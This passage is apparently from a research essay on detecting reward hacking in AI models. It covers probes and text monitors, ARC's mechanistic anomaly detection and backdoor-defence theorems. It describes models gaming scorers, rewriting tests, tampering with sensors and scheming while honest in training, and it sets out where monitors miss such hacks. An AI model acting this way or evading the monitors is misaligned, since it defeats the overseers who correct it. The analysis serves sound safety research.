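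A developer could run both, using the classifier to stop familiar hacks automatically and sending outliers to a reviewer. This would still miss hacks that neither resemble known ones nor stand out as outliers. It would also still produce the false alarms on new but legitimate behavior that troubled ARC, though it would keep them separate from the more reliable flags.

These experiments provide limited evidence of how well classifiers detect unfamiliar hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues tested their detector on new mixtures, but the hacking examples all came from one dataset. Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on new problems and under new prompts, but the shortcuts were of the same few kinds. Their experiment with failed attempts comes closer to testing detectors on unfamiliar hacks, though the detectors had learned from labels that explicitly classed failed attempts as honest.

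*RH-Detect* ran a better test for detectors that read text. It fine-tuned a language model to recognise hacks using five of six data sources, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each source. Fine-tuning improved the average AUROC on five of the six held-out sources, so some of what a detector learns from one collection of hacks can carry over to another, but not always. A comparable experiment for detectors that read activations would train on, say, flattery and padding and test on code tampering.

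Another possibility is to look for something many kinds of hack share. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes for three things a model might represent about an answer: whether it is correct, whether the scoring process will reward it, and how one might exploit that process. The paper defines a hack as an answer that scores at least 0.8 with the flawed scorer but below 0.1 with a trustworthy one. If a model represents an answer as wrong but likely to score well, this could reveal a hack, whether it involves flattery or rewritten tests.

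The experiment asks the model about the same fixed answers at different stages of reinforcement learning and records its activations before it replies. For each quantity, a direction $v$ in activation space gives the score

$$s = \frac{v^{\top} h}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the activation at the last token of the question. Since the text stays the same, any change in the score comes from a change in the model, not from a new exploit in its output. Across training stages, measurements of this kind in the training domain predicted misaligned behaviour outside it. The probes track how a tendency develops and were not designed to classify individual responses. A model can also represent that a wrong answer would be rewarded without acting on it, as any competent examiner of a scoring system must.

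### Reading the transcript instead

Most monitoring today relies on text. One language model reads what another did, including any reasoning it wrote down, and judges whether it cheated. *RH-Detect* tested how well six fairly cheap models do this without special training, using about 5,000 transcripts and answers. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and an accuracy of 93%.

The four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long records of models using tools, where monitoring is most needed, than on the other sources. Their accuracy was 98% to 100% on cases involving tampering with the reward code, but 54% to 72% on cases where the hack manipulated the surrounding system, such as a test's time limit. There were at most 43 cases of this second kind.

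Most of the evidence of cheating in these transcripts was evidently in the actions rather than the written reasoning. In a comparison of input formats, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950. For a smaller monitor, Qwen 3.5 4B, removing it raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, probably because plausible justifications for the cheating distract a weak monitor or even lead it to classify the cheating as acceptable.

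Wilhelm and colleagues give the usual argument for monitoring activations as well as text. Training does not specifically make a model's written reasoning describe its computation accurately, so the reasoning may omit the part that matters. An activation monitor is also harder to fool with a reassuring comment, and it can run before the text is complete. But it requires access to the model's internals, and its output is a number, so a reviewer who receives a high MultiMax score still has to read the transcript. With a text monitor, the reviewer can judge the flag by reading the passage that caused it.

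The experiments don't yet show which source of evidence is better at finding concealed hacks. Qwen3 8B did poorly as a text monitor in the coding experiment, but it is a small model, and GPT-5.4 supplied most of the labels for the same data by reading the files and test results. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which responses were hacks, and Wilhelm and colleagues used GPT-4o. In each case, a hack that left no sign in the material shown to the judge would have counted as honest, and a detector that flagged it would have been marked wrong. Neyman and Christiano wanted to look inside the model to find such hacks. Testing whether a detector can find them would require models in which researchers know the reason for a success independently of anything the model wrote.

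## When reward hacking uses the same reasons as honest success

Even a detector that always identified correctly whether a new success was rewarded because of the same causes as the rewards on the trusted set would still pass some hacks. This is because the causes of past rewards may not be the ones the designers intended, and a single cause can produce honest work in one situation and tampering in another.

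### Hacks already in the trusted set

Christiano's procedure flags a success if an explanation can omit the reasons behind it and still cover at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the trusted reward. In the financial assistant example, suppose instead that laundering accounts for 9% of the trusted reward and price differences between exchanges account for 1%. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an explanation has to cover 98% of the trusted reward. Without laundering it covers only 91%, so every plausibly good sub-explanation includes laundering, and the test wrongly gives a new laundered profit the best possible score. Without price differences it still covers 99%, so the test wrongly flags honest trades that exploit them.

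Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.10 makes the test flag laundering again, and the false alarms stay rare because most of the honest reward comes from two large reasons. If the honest 91% came instead from 13 kinds of trade that contributed 7% each, no value of $\varepsilon$ would separate them from laundering:

| $\varepsilon$ | Honest trades | Laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | All pass | Passes |
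| From 0.07 to just under 0.09 | All flagged | Passes |
| 0.09 or more | All flagged | Flagged |

Contamination does less damage when the hacks are varied. If the 9% consisted of nine unrelated schemes making up 1% each, the test could drop any one of them at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and would flag all nine. Reinforcement learning probably makes the hacks less varied, since an exploit that works becomes more common as training continues.

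Xu told Filan that he wanted to assume the trusted set was clean, and that people might dispute this assumption. He also argued that a large set limits the danger. If an AI has murdered nobody in a million samples, it can't be murdering people at a rate much above one in a million, or somebody would have seen it happen. This argument works for murder but not for laundering that got past the compliance check, because that laundering is recorded as honest profit.

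A trusted set built from high-scoring outputs can be severely contaminated. Nearly all of the high-scoring code in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* was exploitative, so a set built from it would have contained almost nothing but hacks.

One remedy is to audit the set by hand. If a share $q$ of the successes are hacks, and auditors recognise every hack they see, the chance that they find none among $n$ random successes is $(1-q)^n$. To be 95% confident that the share is below $q$, they need a clean sample of

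$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - q)}.$$

Auditors need about 150 successes for a limit of 2% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. They need roughly twice as many if they recognise only half of the hacks, and no number is enough for a hack they can't recognise.

When developers know what the loophole is, they can close it and score the model again. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists but fails once the loophole is closed. If the loophole is a hint in the prompt that contains the answer, developers can supply a wrong hint and see whether the model fails. A small Qwen model that had learned to copy hints did fail when given wrong ones. If the loophole is in the scoring program, developers can correct the program and use it to score the same response again. This method takes little compute and needs no access to activations,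 but it can't detect hacks that exploit a loophole developers haven't found.

Developers can also try to reduce hacking in the first place. Wong and colleagues found that models trained on easier coding problems hacked less. To check whether these models were only learning to hack more slowly, the team doubled the training runs from 400 steps to 800. The hacking rates barely changed, which suggests that easier problems prevent some hacking rather than merely delay it. But a trusted set of easy problems causes trouble later because honest work on hard problems will look unfamiliar, a difficulty that EleutherAI's detectors had.

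A clean set must also be rechecked as the model changes, because the next version may hack a problem that this one solved honestly. Hacking also matters beyond its effect on the detector. In the experiments of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), scores for misaligned behaviour rose clearly around the time that models learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

### Clean outputs with suspect reasons

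Checking outputs would be enough if a good output always came from good reasons. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, trained a model to hack using only answers that were not hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, and this counted as a hack. They proceeded in three steps:

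1. They asked for solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests, even if it had to special-case its solution, or it would get no reward. The model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and discarded any remaining hacks. A language model did the grading, and a check by hand found two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 answers.
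3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the system prompt removed.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest answers with the prompt left in place lowered the hacking rate.

The written reasoning in the 146 answers suggests why. Half of the answers mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. One answer notes that a test expects the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20, considers adding conditions to satisfy it, and then gives a correct function anyway. With the system prompt removed, such reasoning looks like the model's ordinary approach to a problem, and the training apparently taught it that approach. Most of the answers are less suspicious than that one. The researchers drew ten at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven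 innocent.

They also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less, but still more than they did after training with the prompt left in. So the effect also occurs when a model learns from another model's text, although it doesn't always outweigh the benefit of honest examples.

Azarbal and colleagues report that training on these honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A commenter objected that the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so it may have taught the model to hack only when told to. This objection is fair and makes the comparison less striking. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it almost certainly isn't why today's leading models hack.

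These 146 answers would pass any audit of their outputs. Whether they would also undermine a detector that compares mechanisms depends on whether the reasoning about tests affected the code. If the model would have written the same correct function without that reasoning, a sub-explanation can omit it and still explain the trusted success just as well, so a later hack that relies on such reasoning would still be flagged. But if the model wrote correct code because it had worked out what the tests would accept, this mechanism accounts for a good part of the trusted success. No plausibly good sub-explanation can then omit it, so a later hack that uses it would not be flagged.

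We can't tell from the transcripts which of these is true. Another commenter distinguishes two claims. The first is that a model's written reasoning affects how it generalises, and the second is that the underlying cause of its words does. The experiment supports the first claim. The second is the one that matters for a detector that looks at mechanisms, but it is harder to test, because a training step favours whatever change makes the same text more likely, and that change need not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text.

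With little effort, developers can keep out of the trusted set any answer that a model gave under a prompt encouraging it to cheat. This would exclude most of the honest attempts in *HACKTRACE*, because most of its prompts included an instruction to pass the tests by any means necessary. Developers can also discard answers with suspicious reasoning. Dropping every answer that stated an intention to pass the tests would leave about 99 of the 146, and dropping every answer that mentioned a test would leave 73. But this filter works only on reasons that the model wrote down. If developers trained the model to avoid writing them, the same mechanism might remain without appearing in the transcript.

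Asking the model about its attitudes is no substitute, because what a model says it believes can be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* describes a model trained on synthetic documents to make it believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. After this training, the model expressed the belief much more often, even under adversarial prompting and in debate. Yet the documents did not prevent the misalignment that came with learning to hack, whereas prompts that presented hacking as acceptable during training did reduce it.

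### One motive for honesty and tampering

Even with a perfectly clean trusted set, a model could be honest and dishonest for the same reason. ARC's example is a network that predicts videos but wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. In training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gets a chance to help a robot rebellion by giving wrong answers, and does so. In one sense, it has the same reason in both cases, which is to get more paperclips.

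Christiano's reply is to ask what explains the *variation* in the model's answers. Write $b$ for the answer the model believes, $s$ for the answer that would best serve its plot, and $h$ for its decision to be honest, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its output is

$$y = h\,b + (1 - h)\,s.$$

In training $h$ is always 1, so all the variation in $y$ comes from $b$. As in Christiano's reply to Varma, a sub-explanation can replace the whole calculation behind $h$, including the part about paperclips, with the constant 1. This sub-explanation still predicts $b$ on the day of the rebellion, when $h$ becomes 0 and the model outputs $s$, so the test flags the answer. An explanation that includes the motive covers both training and the rebellion, but the test can use the sub-explanation that omits it.

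He expects this to work even for a model that never decides to lie. For example, an AI might honestly predict what it will observe but suspect that it is in a simulation. It might then come to believe that its simulators will insert errors at key moments to influence systems like it. Its predictions would be sensible in ordinary conditions but badly wrong at those moments. The belief that the simulators are about to interfere serves as $h$ here, because it had no effect during training.

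The reply is convincing when the model makes a separate decision that has always come out the same way. It's less clearly convincing for a model that picks whichever action it expects to score best. On a trusted day, the financial assistant might expect a reward of 5 from buying shares and 2 from buying bonds, so it buys shares. On a new day, it expects 1 from shares and 4 from laundering, so it launders. No constant can replace the comparison between actions, because it explains why the assistant buys shares on some days and bonds on others.

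A sub-explanation could still leave out whatever part of the model evaluates laundering, since that part never changed a decision in training. If the assistant uses a separate part to plan crimes, the test then flags the profit. But if it evaluates every plan with one routine, say by forecasting the final bank balance, no separate part can be left out. The procedure has to forbid excluding laundering from the comparison by hand, just as it has to forbid excluding a single triple from the proof about Neyman's circuit.

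Christiano now considers models of this kind a serious possibility. In *Returning to ARC*, he worries that penalising bad behaviour will produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalties. He also thinks a model that would try to take over the US government need not differ in any conceptually surprising way from one that tries to hack into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) to get reward. It would be a smarter model behaving similarly. If he is right, detection methods can't rely on the worse act having a new kind of cause.

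Matolcsi doubts that the right distinction exists. Like Filan, he thinks a broad description of a scheming model's usual reasons would also cover its betrayal, while a narrow one would cause false alarms whenever something new happened. He grants that there may be a way to draw the line somewhere between the two, but says he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have done small, invisible acts of subversion in training. Christiano's reply could then fail, because $h$ would not be constant. If $h$ had been 0 often enough to account for more than $\varepsilon$ of the variation in the trusted answers, the sub-explanation with $h$ fixed at 1 would no longer be plausibly good. Matolcsi suspects that no training set diverse enough to be useful can be free of misbehaviour.

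In the discussion beneath ARC's post, Kumar raised a different objection, that the approach seems unfalsifiable. Refuting it would require a model that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation for its prediction still applies, but the approach seems to define "knowing" so that these can't both be true. Christiano disagreed. He said the underlying claim is that if every small argument that explains the training behaviour also applies to a new input, the model doesn't know that anything odd is happening. People can test this by looking for cases in which a model intuitively does know and no argument distinguishes the two mechanisms. Better still, they can set aside the question of knowledge and look for a plausible trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with its sensors, where no argument distinguishes the two mechanisms. The assistant with one routine for every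 plan is a candidate, but nobody can say whether it qualifies without a definition of "explanation".

Xu suggested handling such a model by flagging any check that was constant in training and has now changed. This is simple but has a serious drawback. Filan gave the example of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, whose users kept insisting that the year was 2023, which no user had done in training. He observed that a changed date like this affects many other things.

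Matolcsi describes an easier problem that ARC often assumes in place of the general one. A trusted model $T$ gives good answers but is very slow, while an untrusted model $U$ has learned to give the same answers quickly. An anomaly is any case where $U$ disagrees with $T$, so nobody has to decide what counts as a different motive. The detector must notice the disagreement in about the time $U$ takes, so it can't just run $T$. ARC's rough idea was to find parts of the two models that play equivalent roles, but Matolcsi is very pessimistic about it. For example, if $U$ were a strong chess network and $T$ searched through every possible continuation of the game, they would often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

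The most direct remedy is to read the explanation instead of only comparing inputs with it. Christiano hopes that understanding why a model is accurate in training would make it possible to predict when it will stop being accurate, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Reading the explanation would expose the shared motive before the model acted on it, but would require a nearly complete explanation of a large model.

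### Explanations that are too coarse

The cameras agree with each other in every trusted case where the diamond is safe, but also after a competent theft. An explanation based only on this agreement will cover both, even though the model's computations may be completely different.

ARC proposes a small test problem that illustrates this in the Game of Life, where simple rules determine which cells of a grid are alive at each step. One sensor watches the cell at position (25, 25) and another the cell at (75, 75). A glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, takes four steps to advance by one cell, so it needs 200 steps to get from the first sensor to the second. In the training examples, whenever the second sensor lights up exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. In the suspect case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

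The explanation "the second sensor responds 200 steps after the first" fits both cases, while an explanation that follows the glider from cell to cell fits only the first case. Christiano's procedure takes the minimum over explanations, so it would pick the detailed one if somebody has found it. But explaining the trusted set doesn't require finding it, because the coarse explanation already accounts for the whole set.

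Kumar's worry about alien concepts is partly about how coarse explanations are. He contrasts two explanations of why a model predicts a safe diamond. One mentions the diamond and the working cameras, and assumes the model predicts well. The other describes the model's circuits in detail but includes little about real diamonds. Christiano answers that the first isn't an acceptable explanation, because an explanation has to show which activations are correlated and how this leads to the predictions.

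That rule excludes empty explanations, but it doesn't determine how much detail is enough. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC doesn't plan to draw a sharp line between things that need an explanation and things that don't. Instead, the search for an explanation would have limited computation, and a measure of quality would indicate what is important to explain. The post says that allocating this computation is crucial and extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to do it. This is especially hard for rare hacks, because explaining a detail that made no difference to any trusted reward looks like a waste of computation.

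Today's detectors use a simpler form of the same compromise, because the mean and covariance they rely on give only a very coarse description of how a model computes its answers.

A larger search budget would help, and so would specifying which distinctions matter, such as whether one glider or two reached the sensors. But specifying distinctions gives up some of the method's appeal, which is that designers don't have to describe the hack in advance. Finer explanations also produce more false alarms. If every glider in the training examples started at the same moment, an explanation that included the starting time would flag an honest glider that started later.

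### Changes outside the model

Sometimes a model behaves as it always has but gets a high reward for a new reason. Suppose a coding model often writes faulty programs, which normally fail their tests. If the testing program crashes and reports every test as passed, the model's reward no longer indicates that it did the task, even though the model hasn't cheated. Training on that reward would make faulty programs more likely.

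Whether a detector notices depends on how much of the process its explanation covers:

| What happens | Model only | Model and scorer | Model, scorer and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing program breaks and passes everything | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |
| A bank's software error doubles the assistant's reported balance | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| A thief the model knows nothing about replaces the diamond with a fake | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
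| Developers replace the scorer with a better one | Passes | May be flagged | May be flagged |

Neyman's test covers the scorer in principle, because it estimates $R(x^*, N(x^*))$ and not just the behaviour of $N$. Past success would be explained by correct programs passing their tests, which doesn't account for a faulty program that passes. Existing detectors cover much less. Those that read a model's activations or perturb its weights examine only that model, and Miao and colleagues' detector examines only the reward model. None of them would detect an error in the bank's software if the inputs looked normal.

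Christiano is not very concerned about cases where the model itself is mistaken. If a model wrongly predicts that the diamond will stay put, he points out, developers can train it on the new data to correct the problem. That's reasonable when the prediction later turns out to be visibly wrong, but less reassuring when a fake diamond is good enough to mislead the model and also look real on camera, since the new data would then confirm the mistake.

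Extending the explanation to a model's surroundings is different from explaining its network, which is a definite computation with available weights. Matolcsi points out that if models can use tools, search the web or consult people, an explanation of their success has to include facts about how the tools work and what a search will find. People can observe these regularities but can't derive them, and many will change for harmless reasons.

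Developers can safeguard the scorer with less effort, and without needing an explanation, by regularly submitting programs they know to be wrong and checking that these still fail. When they change the scorer on purpose, they can run the new version on the stored outputs of the trusted set and see which rewards change. Errors in the wider world are harder to catch this way. For those, developers need a measurement that doesn't depend on the suspect one, such as a statement obtained directly from a second bank. Each of these checks covers only a failure that somebody anticipated.

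## When two mechanisms are too costly to tell apart

Even if an honest success and a reward hack have different mechanisms, and we understand both well enough to separate them, a detector still has to determine which one produced a new success. Because it must check everything the model does, each check has to use little time and compute. Two mechanisms could differ in a way that an investigator with unlimited time would find but that no test within those limits would.

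ARC hopes that two mechanisms are never too hard to tell apart. It conjectures that for any function $f$ that can output 1 for either of two clearly different reasons, some efficient program can determine which reason applied to a given input $x$ with $f(x) = 1$. A program is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The hardest case ARC has found for the conjecture comes from number theory.

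### Primes and impostors

Checking whether a number is prime by looking for divisors takes far too long if the number has hundreds of digits. Fermat's test is much faster. A number $n$ passes if, for a random base $a$ smaller than $n$, dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Repeated squaring makes this remainder quick to compute even when $n$ is enormous.

Every prime passes the Fermat primality test, and most other numbers soon fail it. *Primes — Probably*, a section of an online textbook, shows that the composite numbers 341 and 645 pass with one base but fail with a second. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes with every base. Such numbers, called Carmichael numbers, are rare.

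561 passes for a different reason from a prime. If $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$. This fact alone guarantees that a prime $n$ passes. For 561, it applies separately to the factors 3, 11 and 17, so $a^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, $a^{10}$ on division by 11, and $a^{16}$ on division by 17. By coincidence, 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, so $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by all three primes, and therefore by 561.

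A finer test, Rabin–Miller, reveals the coincidence by checking the steps of the calculation. It writes $n - 1$ as an odd number times a power of 2, raises the base to the odd number, then squares repeatedly. Since 560 is 35 × 16, the calculation for 561 in base 2 starts at $2^{35}$ and takes four squarings to reach $2^{560}$. For the prime 577, it starts at $2^9$ and takes six squarings to reach $2^{576}$.

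| Number | Remainders, each from squaring the last | Value before the first 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 577 (prime) | 512, 186, 553, 576, 1, 1, 1 | 576 |
| 561 (not prime) | 263, 166, 67, 1, 1 | 67 |

If $y^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by a prime $n$, then $n$ divides $(y-1)(y+1)$. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so $y$ must be 1 or $n - 1$. For 577, the value before the first 1 is 576, which is $n - 1$. For 561, it is 67, the remainder of $2^{140}$, even though $2^{280}$ leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime.

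The finer test takes almost no extra computation, because Fermat's test can calculate the same remainders as intermediate steps. These remainders correspond to a network's activations, and they contain the evidence. But the number 67 is not unusual in itself, so a detector has to check how it relates to $n$ and to the 1 that follows it.

An AI whose only concept of a prime is a number that passes Fermat's test would almost never be wrong about random numbers. But if someone asks it for a number above 3 that passes the test and is divisible by 3, it can only find a composite number such as 561, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. ARC fears the same problem with sensors. A model may learn that cameras show smiling faces when people are happy, then search for actions that lead to smiling faces. If making people happy is hard and faking the footage is easy, the search will mostly find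 ways to fake it, however rare fakes were in training.

### How far the example goes

The primes do not refute the conjecture, because an efficient test exists. ARC did not know of any function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart.

ARC also mentions determinants, which can reveal something about a grid of numbers without making it explicit. A determinant is a sum of products, some with minus signs, and each product takes one entry from each row and each column. It may be zero because every product contains a zero, as in the grid with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). It may also be zero because non-zero products cancel, as in the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), where 1 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. Replacing the non-zero entries with random numbers distinguishes the two cases, because the first determinant stays at zero and the second almost certainly does not.

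ARC nevertheless estimated only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The conjecture would apply to every computation, from number theory to neural networks, and such sweeping claims are usually false. The lack of counterexamples isn't strong evidence for it either. Without an exact definition of "distinct mechanisms", people can't be confident of recognising a counterexample, and might change how they categorise mechanisms to avoid accepting one.

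A test can also exist without anybody being able to find it. People had Fermat's primality test for many years before anyone found stronger ones, such as Rabin–Miller, in the 1970s. Training might similarly produce a network containing something like Fermat's test, while its developers have no way to find the equivalent of Rabin–Miller.

ARC would like a procedure that strengthens the weak test automatically, using a hint shorter than the weak test's own description. The hint might be as simple as pointing to certain parts of the test and saying that they should be random. Finding such a short hint might then be no harder than finding the weak test had been. ARC's best hope for this is a randomised version of a primality test called AKS, which replaces the base $a$ with $a + X$, where $X$ is an unknown. If $n$ is prime, then

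$$(a + X)^n = a + X^n \pmod n.$$

This looks like a small change to Fermat's test, but ARC has no general rule that would lead to it. The two bets in *Returning to ARC* are about finding explanations rather than tests, but they face the same difficulty, because an explanation specific enough to separate genuine successes from hacks would itself provide a test.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

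Backdoors make part of the problem precise enough for theorems. ARC expected that recognising a trigger when it arrives would be far easier than inspecting a model for backdoors with no particular input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the first task into a game about a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1:

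1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $D$ supplies the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$, also from $\mathcal{F}$, that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:
$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$
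4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of one function and as many random examples of its behaviour as time allows, but never sees the other function. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

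The trigger must be random because attackers who knew it from the start could choose an original function with an exception at that input, then "insert a backdoor" by moving the exception elsewhere. The original and altered functions could then look the same to the defender.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Rules of the form "output 1 if the payment exceeds some limit" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for one payment, but cannot give 1 for the smaller of two payments and 0 for the larger. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is

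$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

The payment rules show why rigid classes are safe. To change the answer for a random payment, an attacker has to move the limit past it, which changes the answer for every payment in between. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this is possible for only about 0.2% of triggers. But if a class can assign answers freely to $d$ equally likely points, the attacker can change only the trigger's answer, which affects just $1/d$ of the inputs and leaves nothing odd about the function.

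The winning defence learns from a random sample of examples, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers, and predicts what the original function would output on the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output, the defender rejects the input. For a VC dimension of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, samples of about 200,000 examples would be enough to win more than 99.9% of games.

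In general this defence takes exponential time, but it is efficient if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can nearly always find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, at least in a standard theoretical model where programs can query a random function. In a suitable class of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker has no near-copy of the original to switch to, but a learner also has no pattern to find.

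### Defence by looking inside

The voting defence uses the function only as a source of examples, but Christiano and colleagues also found a defence based on how the function produces its answer. It applies to decision trees, where a series of yes-or-no questions about the input leads to a leaf containing the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only one in $2^{20}$ reaches a given leaf that is 20 questions deep. So in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs can need 20 questions or more.

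If a backdoor affects few enough inputs, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original decision tree or the altered one. The trigger is random, so it is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original. The defender can therefore count the questions on an input's path through the tree and reject the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other examples. It is the closest result in the theory to the detector ARC wants, though decision trees are far simpler than neural networks.

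Looking for rare internal events does not always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every logic gate receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so nothing inside the formula looks unusual when the trigger arrives. A simpler, equivalent version of the formula has a part that is active almost only on the trigger. Detectors that look for unusual activations can therefore miss a mechanism because of how the computation happens to be arranged.

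Christiano and colleagues showed that a more powerful class of functions, polynomial-size Boolean circuits, is not efficiently defendable under two standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation can scramble programs efficiently. If both hold, an attacker can alter a circuit on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss at telling whether it was altered, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

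A defender with unlimited time would still win, because a change to one input out of $2^n$ is far too small for the attacker to hide by flexibility alone. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the difference. The result also doesn't rule out a fast test for a given circuit. Christiano and colleagues note that the defender could easily recognise the trigger with a secret used in making the circuit. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their particular construction but could well produce a network that is obscure in a looser sense. Access to the training process might then help in the way the secret does.

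They also acknowledge that the game differs from the case of a deceptive model. Such a model need not misbehave on a randomly chosen input, as the game requires, and the voting defence may work only because of that rule. The defence also relies on learning a clean copy, but the worry is that learning produced the deception. They see more promise in defences like the one for decision trees, but have few examples. They don't know, for instance, whether circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the input are efficiently defendable.

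### Later theorems

A backdoor that a model learns from data is easier to deal with than one an attacker builds by hand. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model a hidden rule that also works on new inputs, a defender with $m$ labelled examples of their own can run the same training procedure to recover the rule. The attacker also can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, because training would have to learn it.

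Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using hidden rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model followed it on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed near chance accuracy, about 50%. In the second case, the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples without learning the rule.

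This is a reason to worry less that training will produce obfuscated circuits. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without, and these can be hard to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text, and the defender obtained labels by probing the model. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy from 10,000 examples. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. Neither the labelled examples nor the matching distribution is available when a financial assistant launders money for the first time after training.

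Another line of work removes backdoors without detecting them. Christiano and colleagues describe a concurrent paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024), in which the defender only has to produce an answer that is accurate on average. For functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, the defender can do this efficiently just by querying the suspect model. This is enough for a classifier, but a clean answer doesn't show whether a model got its reward by doing the task as intended.

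### Comparison with a slow trusted model

In ARC's easier version of the problem, the detector only has to flag disagreements between a fast untrusted model $U$ and a slow trusted model $T$, in about the time $U$ takes to run. According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks it must solve this version to have any chance of solving the general one.

There is some reason to think we can tell the two mechanisms apart. $U$ solves the same problems as $T$, so something inside $U$ must predict $T$'s answer, and may still predict it when $U$ outputs something else. We can tell some primality tests apart. If $T$ searches for divisors one by one and $U$ runs Fermat's test, they disagree on 561, and Rabin–Miller detects the disagreement in about the time $U$ takes. But mathematicians found Rabin–Miller by understanding primes better rather than by matching the steps of Fermat's test to those of the divisor search.

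That kind of matching was ARC's rough plan, and Matolcsi's chess example shows why he has little faith in it. A strong chess network would have to be matched with minimax, an exhaustive search that assumes both players always choose their best option. Minimax's running time grows exponentially with the length of the game, so the network's activations could correspond to only a tiny part of the search.

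Matolcsi is just as pessimistic about more realistic pairs of models. If $U$ answers in a single pass through its network while $T$ writes out a long chain of reasoning, it isn't clear which parts of the two should correspond. He concludes that $T$ determines what counts as an anomaly but gives little help in detecting one.

Comparing the move a chess network plays with the move it rates highest might reveal that it is losing on purpose. But this method doesn't use minimax, which rather supports Matolcsi's point.

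Developers could instead run $T$ on many past inputs and train a classifier to predict $T$'s answers from $U$'s activations. But if $U$'s answers matched $T$'s on all of those inputs, the classifier might learn to predict $U$'s answer instead. It would then repeat $U$'s answer even when that answer was deceptive.

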